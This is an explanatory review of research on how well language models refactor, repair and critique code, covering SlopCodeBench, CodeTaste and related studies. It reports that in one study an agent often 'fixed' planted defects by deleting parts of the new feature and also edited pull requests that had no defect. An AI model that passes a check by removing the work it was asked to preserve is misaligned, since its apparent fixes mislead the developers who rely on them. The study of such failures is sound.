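# Can language models improve the code they write? Evidence on refactoring, self-repair and self-critique

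## What it takes for a model to improve its own code

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs and revise existing ones, including their own. Much of the code they write works but is harder to read or change than it needs to be. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of methods for improving such code, cites an early analysis of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions to Java and Python tasks, of which 1,930 had problems of style or maintainability. Other programs contain undetected bugs. A model needs several skills to fix these problems in its own code, and it can have some of them without the others.

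Refactoring means changing the structure of code to make it easier to read or extend without changing its behaviour. The refactored code must give the same results as the original for every valid input, a requirement programmers call behaviour preservation. Fixing a bug is different because it changes some results on purpose. A person who asks a model to "improve this" often wants both refactoring and bug fixes.

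### An example function

The Python function below should return the last `n` items of a list.

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    """Return the last n items of a list."""
    result = []
    if n == 0:
        return result
    else:
        start = len(items) - n
        for i in range(start, len(items)):
            item = items[i]
            result.append(item)
        return result
```

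For the list `[1, 2, 3]` and `n = 2`, the function correctly returns `[2, 3]`. For `n = 5`, it returns `[2, 3, 1, 2, 3]` without raising an error. The starting position is −2, and Python counts negative positions back from the end of the list, so the loop collects the last two items before starting again at the front.

The function is also longer than it needs to be. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of tangled code, counts the independent paths through a function. For a simple function, it equals the number of branches and loops plus one, so `last_items` scores 3.

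A programmer who knows Python might replace the whole body with `return items[-n:]`, which returns everything from the nth-last item onwards. The complexity falls to 1, and `n = 5` now correctly gives `[1, 2, 3]`. But `n = 0`, which used to give an empty list, now wrongly gives the whole list, because `-0` is `0` and the slice starts at the first item. `return items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]` is also one line and handles both cases.

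### Five jobs in one request

Improving `last_items` involves five jobs:

1. Noticing a fault, here the surplus lines and the wrong result for `n = 5`.
2. Choosing a change. A slice would do, and so would keeping the loop and stopping `start` from going below zero.
3. Carrying the change out, which in a large project can mean editing every file that uses the function.
4. Keeping behaviour the same wherever it was already right, as with `n = 0`.
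5. Judging the result and deciding whether to keep it.

Researchers also use some broader terms that apply across this list. Generation is producing a solution, such as a program or a code change. Verification is judging whether a solution is correct. Critique is explaining what is wrong with a solution, where the fault lies and why. For example, "`start` goes negative when `n` exceeds the length of the list" is a critique, rather than just a verdict like "this function is incorrect".

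Self-correction is a model's revision of its own earlier output. The model may work from that output alone or with external feedback, meaning information it did not produce itself, such as test results, compiler errors or a person's comment. A test that runs `last_items([1, 2, 3], 5)` and reports the mismatch largely relieves the model of having to notice the error itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. According to the survey, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order.

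Many of the experiments use coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it marks the programming task as done. The same model is not an agent in this sense when it only answers a single request.

Models can be much better at repairing a fault than at noticing it. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases from open-source projects in which one pull request (a proposed set of changes) introduced a defect and a later one repaired it. They gave agents the first task without mentioning the defect. Across eleven models, the agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases on average, but did so without introducing the defect in only 14.8%. When five of the models were then given a description of the defect, they removed it in 91.2% of cases on average. The same five had succeeded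 in 19.9% of cases when they had to foresee it.

Those last two figures measure slightly different things. The lower one also requires the agent to finish the original task, and for the higher one the agents repaired code that people had written. Still, the five models finished the original task in about 75% of cases, so failure there cannot account for most of the difference. In one case, the agent had to change the order of two steps in a library that builds Python classes, and the reordered code read the same generator twice. A Python generator yields its values only once, so the second read returned nothing. All eleven models missed the problem, which the project eventually fixed with a single line.

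A model that can carry out a change may still fail to choose the right one. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents perform well when someone specifies a refactoring in detail, but often fail to find the refactoring that human developers chose. A bad choice can also look like a success. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests and asked agents to review the changes and fix any problems. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models in the study, got rid of the defects in 80% of its 125 runs. But in 35% of runs it did so by removing part of the new feature, usually by deleting a file, so only 45% counted as repairs.

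When an external checker showed the agent where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, the share of Fable's runs with a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 45% to 93%. Wynter's company sells that checker, so the size of the gain should be treated with caution. The checker also warned agents when they had removed a file, so the improvement does not come only from agents noticing violations better. Agents working without the checker also usually edited five further pull requests that contained no defect.

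More careful review can make it harder for a model to keep the code's behaviour the same. Patel and colleagues had three models review their own finished changes and repair whatever they found. With Claude Opus 5, the share of cases that met both requirements rose from 24.5% to 35.8%, while the share that met the original requirement fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern, with a larger loss on the original task. In another part of the study, a prompt to consider unstated edge cases led Opus to anticipate a defect in a networking library, but Opus also made extra clean-up changes that broke the original tests.

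### Why judging might be easier than writing, and when it is not

We might expect a model to judge code better than it writes it, because some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid quickly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this idea to the distinction between recognising and recalling in the psychology of memory, and to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that a person can confirm a possible bug pointed out by a model far more easily than find it unaided.

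Leike's example depends on somebody having already found the bug. A judge who receives only the program has to look for one. A judge can check a Sudoku grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes, but `last_items` is correct only if it works for every list and every valid `n`. A single bad input proves it wrong, though finding that input takes a search much like the one required to write the function. Refactoring likewise preserves behaviour only if the old and new programs behave alike on every input, and no general algorithm can decide this for two arbitrary programs.

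Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but which people can check quickly. This check covers what a visitor ordinarily sees. It would probably miss a fault that appears only with rare inputs, and it doesn't show how hard the code is to change.

A judge also needs a standard to judge the code against. The description at the top of `last_items` does not mention lists with fewer than `n` items, where the function could sensibly either return all of them or raise an error. If nobody has written the requirement down, the judge has to work out what it should have been, which is part of writing the program.

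Tests give a model a quick way to check whether its code is correct, but they miss some errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a second check of model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The online judge of the website LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Readability has no comparable test. Complexity scores help, but incorrect code can get the best possible score. For example, `return items[-n:]` gets that score as a way to return the last `n` items, but it returns the whole list when `n` is 0.

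### Three meanings of a trade-off

People can mean three different things by a trade-off between generation and critique, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

In the weakest sense, a trade-off between writing and judging code means only that a model is better at one than the other. Neither skill comes at the expense of the other, and both may be high. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging in 37 models, using mathematics, logic and knowledge questions but no programming tasks. Better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But models gained least from judging when they filtered their own answers, and strong solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. A model's average accuracy as a judge is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is at judging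 its own work.

Training can also create a trade-off, where practice at producing answers or checking them leaves the other skill unchanged or makes it worse. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its answers also improved the answers it produced, but training it to produce answers did not improve its checking. Lu and colleagues found that training models to reason at length reduced what they gained from checking their own answers but made them more useful for checking answers from other model families. They suggest that a model that already checks its work while solving has less to gain from a separate check afterwards, so the smaller gain may not mean that the models lost a skill. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3, a family with this kind of training, against 1–2% for two older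 families.

The third meaning concerns a fixed budget, where every attempt or token (the unit of text that a model processes) spent on checking is unavailable for writing. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the cost with a simple formula. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and one check uses λ times as many tokens as one solution, then the total cost, measured in solutions, is

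C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

With the specially trained checkers, each check takes twice as much computation as writing a solution (λ = 2), so writing one solution and checking it 32 times takes as much computation as writing 65 unchecked solutions. On competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model did better at low compute budgets by writing many solutions and taking the most common answer. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match that approach, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

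A majority vote does not transfer directly to programs, since two correct programs rarely match line for line. Kadam tested an alternative on four models, generating several programs and keeping the one that ranked highest. Much of the ranking's weight was on a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. With the same number of model calls for each technique, this matched or beat both self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures the ranking did not use. Generating several programs was a good use of the calls, but the method still needed a way to choose among them, and much of that choice depended on the analyser rather than the model.

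### Whose code the evidence concerns

Much of the evidence on how models improve code comes from code that people or other models wrote. Of the 50 studies reviewed in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 35 took their data from open-source projects, and only two built new datasets by prompting language models.

How well a model repairs code can depend heavily on where the code came from. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of bugs in human-written code but fewer than 20% of those in faulty solutions from two smaller models. When it also saw the test results, it fixed between 45% and 50% of the bugs in the smaller models' programs. GPT-5.2 wrote none of these programs, and the groups may differ in more than authorship, since a failed attempt at a whole problem can be much further from working than sound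 code with a small mistake.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models reviewing their own code with models reviewing each other's, which most studies don't do. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets and returned a final version of every program, without running any code. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

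| Writer | Draft alone | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own drafts and damaged Claude's, but the general strength of the two models could explain much of this, even if models are no better at revising their own code than another model's. Only 10 of Claude's drafts were faulty, against 33 of Codex's, so there was far less to fix in Claude's drafts and more to break. Claude was also the better reviewer of both sets. It fixed 26 of the faulty Codex drafts, while Codex fixed 21, and it broke 3 of its own working programs, while Codex broke 13 of them.

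Xiang and colleagues measured whether the programs were correct, but not whether they became simpler. Few experiments have made the same comparison for refactoring, by giving a model a tangled function it wrote and a similar one by another author and measuring how well it cleans up each.

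## What happens when agents keep extending their own programs

Most programs grow as people ask for new features, and how hard each feature is to add depends partly on how the programmer arranged the earlier code. An agent that works on one program for long enough is mostly editing code it wrote itself. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for this situation, and ran 15 models on it.

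### One program, several specifications

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each with between three and eight checkpoints, which makes 196 checkpoints in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification, and writes a program to match. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification that extends the old one, together with the files it left behind last time. If xᵢ is the specification at checkpoint i, and yᵢ is the state of the files when the agent π stops work, then

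yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the empty folder. Nothing else carries over. Every checkpoint opens a new conversation, so the agent has to work out from its own files why it built things the way it did. It does not know what later specifications will ask for. It never sees the tests either, although the specifications contain some worked examples.

The specifications cover only what a user of the program can observe, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. In many other benchmarks, agents extend code that people wrote, so they never have to deal with the consequences of their own poor design decisions.

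One of the problems, `code_search`, asks for a tool that searches a folder of source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or a regular expression (a pattern that describes text), and print the position of every match.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure, using placeholders. The pattern `print($X)` should find every call to `print` with one argument, whatever the argument is.
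4. Select pieces of code by more detailed rules, and rewrite the matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

Plain text search is enough for the first two checkpoints. The third requires the program to parse each language, breaking each file into its grammatical parts. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic into its main search loop at the start must rework that loop at checkpoint 2 and again at checkpoint 5, while an agent that gave every language the same interface only has to add new parsers. Both designs can pass the tests at checkpoint 1, and the Python-specific one is quicker to write. In one solution, almost all the decisions ended up in one 117-line function, `find_matches_in_file()`, which had a branch for each kind of rule and more branches inside its main loop.

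### Measuring the damage

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. They call the first one structural erosion, which is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a complexity mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

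erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Take a program with three functions, with complexities of 4, 5 and 12 and lengths of 16, 25 and 100 lines. Their masses are 4 × 4 = 16, 5 × 5 = 25 and 12 × 10 = 120. Only the last function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 120/161, or about 0.75.

Suppose the agent splits the largest function into three, with complexities of 5, 4 and 5 and 36 lines each. No function is above 10 any more, so erosion drops to 0, whether or not the split makes the code easier to follow. The program still makes just as many decisions. The old function's complexity of 12 meant 11 branches, and the three new functions have 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 branches between them. The code is probably easier to read and test if each new function does one clear job, but it may be harder to follow than before if the agent cut the old function at arbitrary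 points.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code, or that duplicate the structure of other code) / (all lines).

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 20 lines are both, its verbosity is 80/200 = 0.40. The researchers wrote 137 rules for spotting wasteful code. One habit they had in mind was creating variables that the program uses only once, such as `item` in the earlier `last_items` function. That function has a complexity of only 3, so it would add nothing to erosion.

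Neither measure tests whether the program works, and erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018). It predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better (0.167), but the program's length in lines was a better predictor of both passing (−0.212) and cost (0.502). A high erosion score still shows that an agent has packed its logic into a few large functions, which programmers have good reasons to dislike.

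### How the programs changed

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. By this standard, no model finished any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 solved the most checkpoints, 14.8% (29 of 196), and MiniMax M2.7 solved the fewest, 2.0%.

This all-or-nothing scoring makes the agents look less capable than they are. An agent that makes a small mistake at the first checkpoint and never fixes it fails the whole problem. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.5's score rose to 28.1%. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows directly, at 66.8% of checkpoints. So its programs usually did their main job but failed on something less obvious.

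The structure of the code got worse in most runs, with erosion rising in 77% and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last, and the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. A program naturally gains complex functions as it grows, but growth alone does not raise erosion, because erosion is a proportion.

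In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a problem called `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the program's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, the function used `argparse`, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, Opus had replaced this with a hand-written loop that handled seven options in two forms each, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. The loop had fourteen nearly identical branches, where one helper function would have been enough.

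Copying of this kind accounts for most of the rise in verbosity. The proportion of duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of other wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the benchmark, had described the habit in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also complained that an agent will add `if` statements to large blocks of code and avoid changing the existing structure, "even when it wrote that structure itself".

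Pass rates also fell as the problems went on. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of last ones, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. The tangled code may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from other causes. Later specifications may be harder, and when an agent crashed partway through a problem, all its remaining checkpoints scored zero. Isolating the code's effect would have required agents to attempt the same late checkpoints starting from cleaner code.

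### Compared with code that people maintain

Programs written by people also get messier with age. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements from 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 saved changes from each project's history. In the table, a step is one checkpoint for agents and the gap between two sampled changes for people. The human figures for growth per step are medians.

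| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

A project's popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000.

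The difference in level is large, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the work between two sampled changes in a human project could be a small edit or months of development. The programs also differ in kind. Many of the human projects are libraries and frameworks, whereas most SlopCodeBench tasks involve building command-line tools and small web services, which need a lot of branching to read options and choose an action. The benchmark's specifications would work for any programming language, but the researchers tested only Python because of the cost, so the figures may not apply to languages with different conventions.

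### Asking for better code

In the main runs, the agents received instructions to write a program that fully meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." They were not asked for tidy code. The results therefore show what agents do by default, without a refactoring step, which might have led to better code.

Developers often give agents more help than this. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a critique of the first version, objects to both the bare prompt and the loss of context between checkpoints. In its author's own projects, each task comes with notes on which files to change and which patterns to follow.

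Orlanski and colleagues tried two fuller prompts. In the anti-slop prompt, they told the agent to group related functions, keep the code clean and avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and "a ton of helper methods". In the plan-first prompt, they told it to plan, write a simple solution, check the edge cases and then refactor. They ran three models on the whole benchmark with each prompt.

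| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
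| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

A few lines of instruction lowered GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the human projects, so these models can clearly write code with a flatter structure. But the number of checkpoints GPT-5.5 strictly solved also fell, from 29 to 18.

That loss may overstate the harm, since one early mistake can cause failures at several checkpoints. When only each checkpoint's own tests were counted, GPT-5.5's solve rate fell from 28.1% to 24.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 23.5% to 25.5%. With one run for each model and prompt, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the strict solve rate fell in five of the six comparisons and rose in none.

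Both prompts mainly improved the initial code. Quality still tended to decline from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The wording may partly explain this, because from the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also includes an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which gives the agent little reason to rework old code. The plan-first prompt does include an instruction to refactor, but it produced more erosion than the anti-slop prompt in all three models.

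### Newer models

Models released since the paper have made little progress on the strict score. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, the best result in late November 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 13.3%. Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the core tests, at 74.0%.

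Erosion has not steadily improved either. Fable 5.1 scored 0.47, close to GPT-5.5, while GPT-6 Sol at its medium setting scored 0.79, the worst on the leaderboard, despite having the second-best strict solve rate. Three of the newer models appear at two levels of reasoning effort, and all three had lower erosion at the higher level. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, while its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. Of the three, only GPT-6 Astra solved more checkpoints at the higher level.

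These comparisons are rough because the leaderboard does not list which prompt each model received. Some of the older entries match the paper's anti-slop and plan-first runs. The verbosity column is also hard to use. Verbosity should include every line that matches a rule for wasteful code, but GPT-6 Astra has 83% of lines matching and a verbosity of only 16%. The two columns may use different sets of rules.

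Dex Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, got higher scores when he ran models on a small part of the benchmark. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol each strictly solved 10 of 30 checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 solved 8 and 7. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Snorkel AI rates four of the six problems, which are named in Tabbit's summary of the trial, *SlopCodeBench* (2026), as easy, compared with 12 of the full 36. Each model also had only one run, except Kimi K3, which had one with each of two providers. All the models accumulated defects as the problems went on.

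HumanLayer tried something similar on its own software, letting agents develop a codebase for three or four months with light supervision. The team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The codebase grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines and included an elaborate control system spread over four processes, which communicated through several channels. The team eventually archived all of it. This is a single case with no comparison, reported by someone who sells a more closely supervised way of working. Leaving bad code for agents to find is also a different test from asking them to tidy it.

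*Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) traces the problem to how companies train coding models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model is rewarded when its output passes an automatic check, such as a test suite, whether or not the code is well designed. A bad design may not cause problems until months later, when somebody has to change the code. This kind of training would explain why agents that can write flatter code don't do so unless asked. Horthy acknowledges that current benchmarks cannot prove the broader claim that agents fail to maintain code quality over time.

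### Cleaning up along the way

Some developers already have agents clean up the code that agents write. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), the developer Peter Steinberger reports spending about 20% of his working time on refactoring, all of it through agents. The work includes removing duplicated and unused code and reorganising files.

Several coding tools now offer this as a ready-made step. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier*, an add-on with about 347,000 installs, reduces nesting, removes redundancy and improves names in recently changed code, and is instructed to leave the code's behaviour alone. Sawers's *Anthropic open-sources its internal code-simplifier agent* reports that the Claude Code team had already been using it internally. Some developers wondered whether it would be cheaper to have the model write cleaner code in the first place. Nous Research's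 *Simplify Code*, a similar command for the Hermes agent, has four reviewers examine the latest changes in parallel, then applies the fixes that seem worthwhile. The installs show that people want such a step, but Anthropic publishes no measurements of how well its version works.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) is a large test of a separate clean-up pass, but on other people's code. A small model refactored programming-contest solutions and succeeded more often when it could consult a code-analysis tool. Nobody seems to have tested running a simplify command between SlopCodeBench checkpoints.

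*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which agents were asked to clean up their code while they worked. Four models worked on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems under several conditions. In one, the agent received no extra messages. In another, it received a reminder after every turn in which it had changed code. The reminder asked it to review the functions it had just changed, simplify nested logic, move separate jobs into well-named helper functions, preserve the behaviour and run the tests, and warned against pointless one-line helpers. A third condition added a complexity report to the reminder, listing every function the agent had just changed that had a complexity above 6.

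The reminder is a control for the report. If agents tidied their code only because they were repeatedly interrupted and asked to, the reminder alone should work as well as the report.

The table shows the effects on erosion at the final checkpoint and, in the last column, the change in the share of hidden tests the final program passed.

| Model | Effect of reminder alone | Erosion with reminder | Further effect of complexity report | Effect of report on tests passed |
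|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 points |

The reminder alone was nearly enough to eliminate erosion in Haiku's code. The other three models' code still had a lot of erosion with the reminder, and the report removed almost all of it. With the report, agents went back to between 87% and 94% of the functions it listed, and at least 94% of the listed functions ended up within the limit. With the reminder alone, at most 18% of the overly complex functions that agents edited ended up within the limit.

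Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that models fix a bug far more reliably once someone describes it. But the report, unlike the reminder, also gave agents a numerical target. Chapados and colleagues point out that to separate the effect of the measurements from that of the target, they would need to test agents with the target but no measurements.

Erosion can fall to nearly zero without the code becoming that much simpler, as the three-function example showed. To check for this, the researchers took the programs from both conditions, merged every function called from only one place back into its caller, and measured erosion again. Only 9% to 14% of the report's effect remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, so most of their improvement came from splitting large functions into pieces.

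The agents also simplified some of the logic. The total number of branches in those three models' programs fell by 14% to 16%, and splitting code cannot by itself lower that total. The researchers read the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately.

The effect also depended on what the report measured. Some agents instead received a report listing the lines that their own tests never ran. On SlopCodeBench, that report raised erosion for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. When agents received both reports, erosion still fell to nearly zero, but the share of hidden tests passed dropped by an estimated 1.7 points. The margin of error just includes zero, although some of the researchers' other analyses suggest a small but real loss.

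The complexity report on its own had no detectable effect on correctness. Agents that received it built each new feature on flatter code, with erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, but they passed about as many tests as agents given only a reminder. So at this scale, large and complicated functions are probably not the main reason that agents fail the later checkpoints. Chapados and colleagues expect tidier structure to matter more in much larger programs. They also note that many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases in simple code that leaves little to refactor.

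## Carrying out a refactoring compared with choosing one

An agent with a complexity report has a list of functions to change and a criterion for stopping. Someone tidying a large project usually has no such list and must decide what is wrong with the structure before changing anything. CodeTaste (Thillen et al.) tests carrying out a refactoring separately from choosing one, by giving agents the same refactoring once with a detailed description of the change and once with only a hint about where to look.

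### A hundred refactorings that people made

The researchers searched public GitHub projects for commits (saved sets of changes) in which developers had reorganised their code. They kept only commits that changed at least 45 files, and dropped those whose messages included words such as "fix". The final set has 100 refactorings from 87 projects in six programming languages.

These changes are large. The developers edited an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines, and the biggest change ran to 18,821 lines. By comparison, the changes in *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of developers' refactorings in Java projects, average 1.1 files and 52 lines. GPT-5.1 Codex gets 75% of those right, according to Thillen and colleagues.

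Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two prompts for each task. The detailed prompts average 1,921 characters and specify what to move, rename or replace. The short prompts average 38 characters and name only a focus area, such as "Refactor routing system". The researchers read all the short prompts to make sure none gave away the answer. With either prompt, the agent starts from the project as it was before the developers' change. It can run the tests but can't see the project's later history.

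### Scoring a refactoring

Tests can show that a program still works, but an unchanged program will also pass them. Thillen and colleagues therefore used static rules to check whether the agent had made the intended change. These rules are search patterns that match code by its grammatical structure, without running it.

An additive rule describes a pattern the refactoring should add. It must match nothing in the old code and at least one place in the developers' new version. A reductive rule describes a pattern the refactoring should remove, so it must match at least one place in the old code and nothing in the new version. In one JavaScript project, for example, the developers replaced a general helper, `useStoreSelector`, with separate helpers for each kind of data. The reductive rule matches any call to `useStoreSelector`. The additive rule matches calls to any helper whose name starts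 with `use` and ends with `Store`, so `useSettingStore` and `useSystemStore` are both acceptable.

An agent wrote these rules from the old code and the detailed description. It couldn't read the developers' new code. It learned only how often each proposed rule matched that code, which made it harder to copy the developers' exact lines into the rules. A task has about 18 additive and 63 reductive rules on average.

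The alignment score combines the rules with the tests:

alignment = pass × (rules met / all rules).

An additive rule is met if it matches anywhere in the agent's version, and a reductive rule is met if it matches nowhere. The researchers ran the test suite five times on the old code and five times on the developers' version, to allow for tests that fail at random. "Pass" is 1 if the agent's version passes at least as many tests as the worst of those runs and fails no more, and 0 otherwise. The developers' own change scores 100% by construction, and untouched code scores 0.

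One of the tasks comes from gqlgen, a tool that generates server code in the Go language. Its developers replaced the type name `interface{}` with its newer equivalent, `any`. The task has 17 additive and 73 reductive rules. Given only the prompt "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", Sonnet 4.5 edited about 193 files and met all 17 additive rules. But it left some uses of `interface{}` that six reductive rules still matched, so it met 17 + 67 = 84 of the 90 rules, or 93.3%. The alignment score is also 93.3% if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

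That multiplication can sharply lower a score. Given detailed instructions for a task from Mockito, a Java testing library, Sonnet 4.5 met 99% of the rules, but its version of the project did not build. GPT-5.2 met 100% on the same task, and its version built.

### Results with and without instructions

Thillen and colleagues tested five models. With the short prompts, they also tried two ways of planning. In one, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a new run. In the other, the agent wrote five plans, and Sonnet 4.5 used the detailed description of the developers' change to pick the closest one. The table shows average alignment scores.

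| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Focus area, plan first | Focus area, informed judge picks plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With detailed instructions, the models differed most in whether they kept the code working. GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 76% of tasks, and no other model managed more than 49%. The way the agents edited code may partly explain this. In the cases the researchers studied closely, GPT-5.2 edited individual places, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands over many files at once. GPT-5.2's approach cost $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 had the higher pass rate even though it ran the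 tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Without instructions, GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 87% of tasks, more than it did with instructions, but met only 10.6% of the rules. It also changed much less code, an average of 632 lines compared with 1,978 with instructions. Small changes are less likely to break anything, but they are also unlikely to amount to the developers' reorganisation.

When GPT-5.2 planned first, its average change grew to 1,672 lines and its score nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.1%. With 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide, at about 4 points either side of the first score and 6 points either side of the second. MiniMax's score halved with planning. Unlike the direct prompt, the planning prompt also included instructions to explore the code in depth and settle all the design choices, so some of the gain may come from those instructions.

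GPT-5.2 could not have reached 20.6% alone, because the judge that chose among its five plans already knew the answer. The score suggests that one of the five was often closer to the developers' choice than the single plan GPT-5.2 would otherwise have followed. The researchers did not test whether GPT-5.2 could pick out that plan itself. The extra plans did not help Sonnet 4.5, and a follow-up check suggested that the plans, rather than the judge, were the reason. When the judge could also choose the original single plan, Sonnet's estimated share of rules met recovered from 17.3% to 21.7%.

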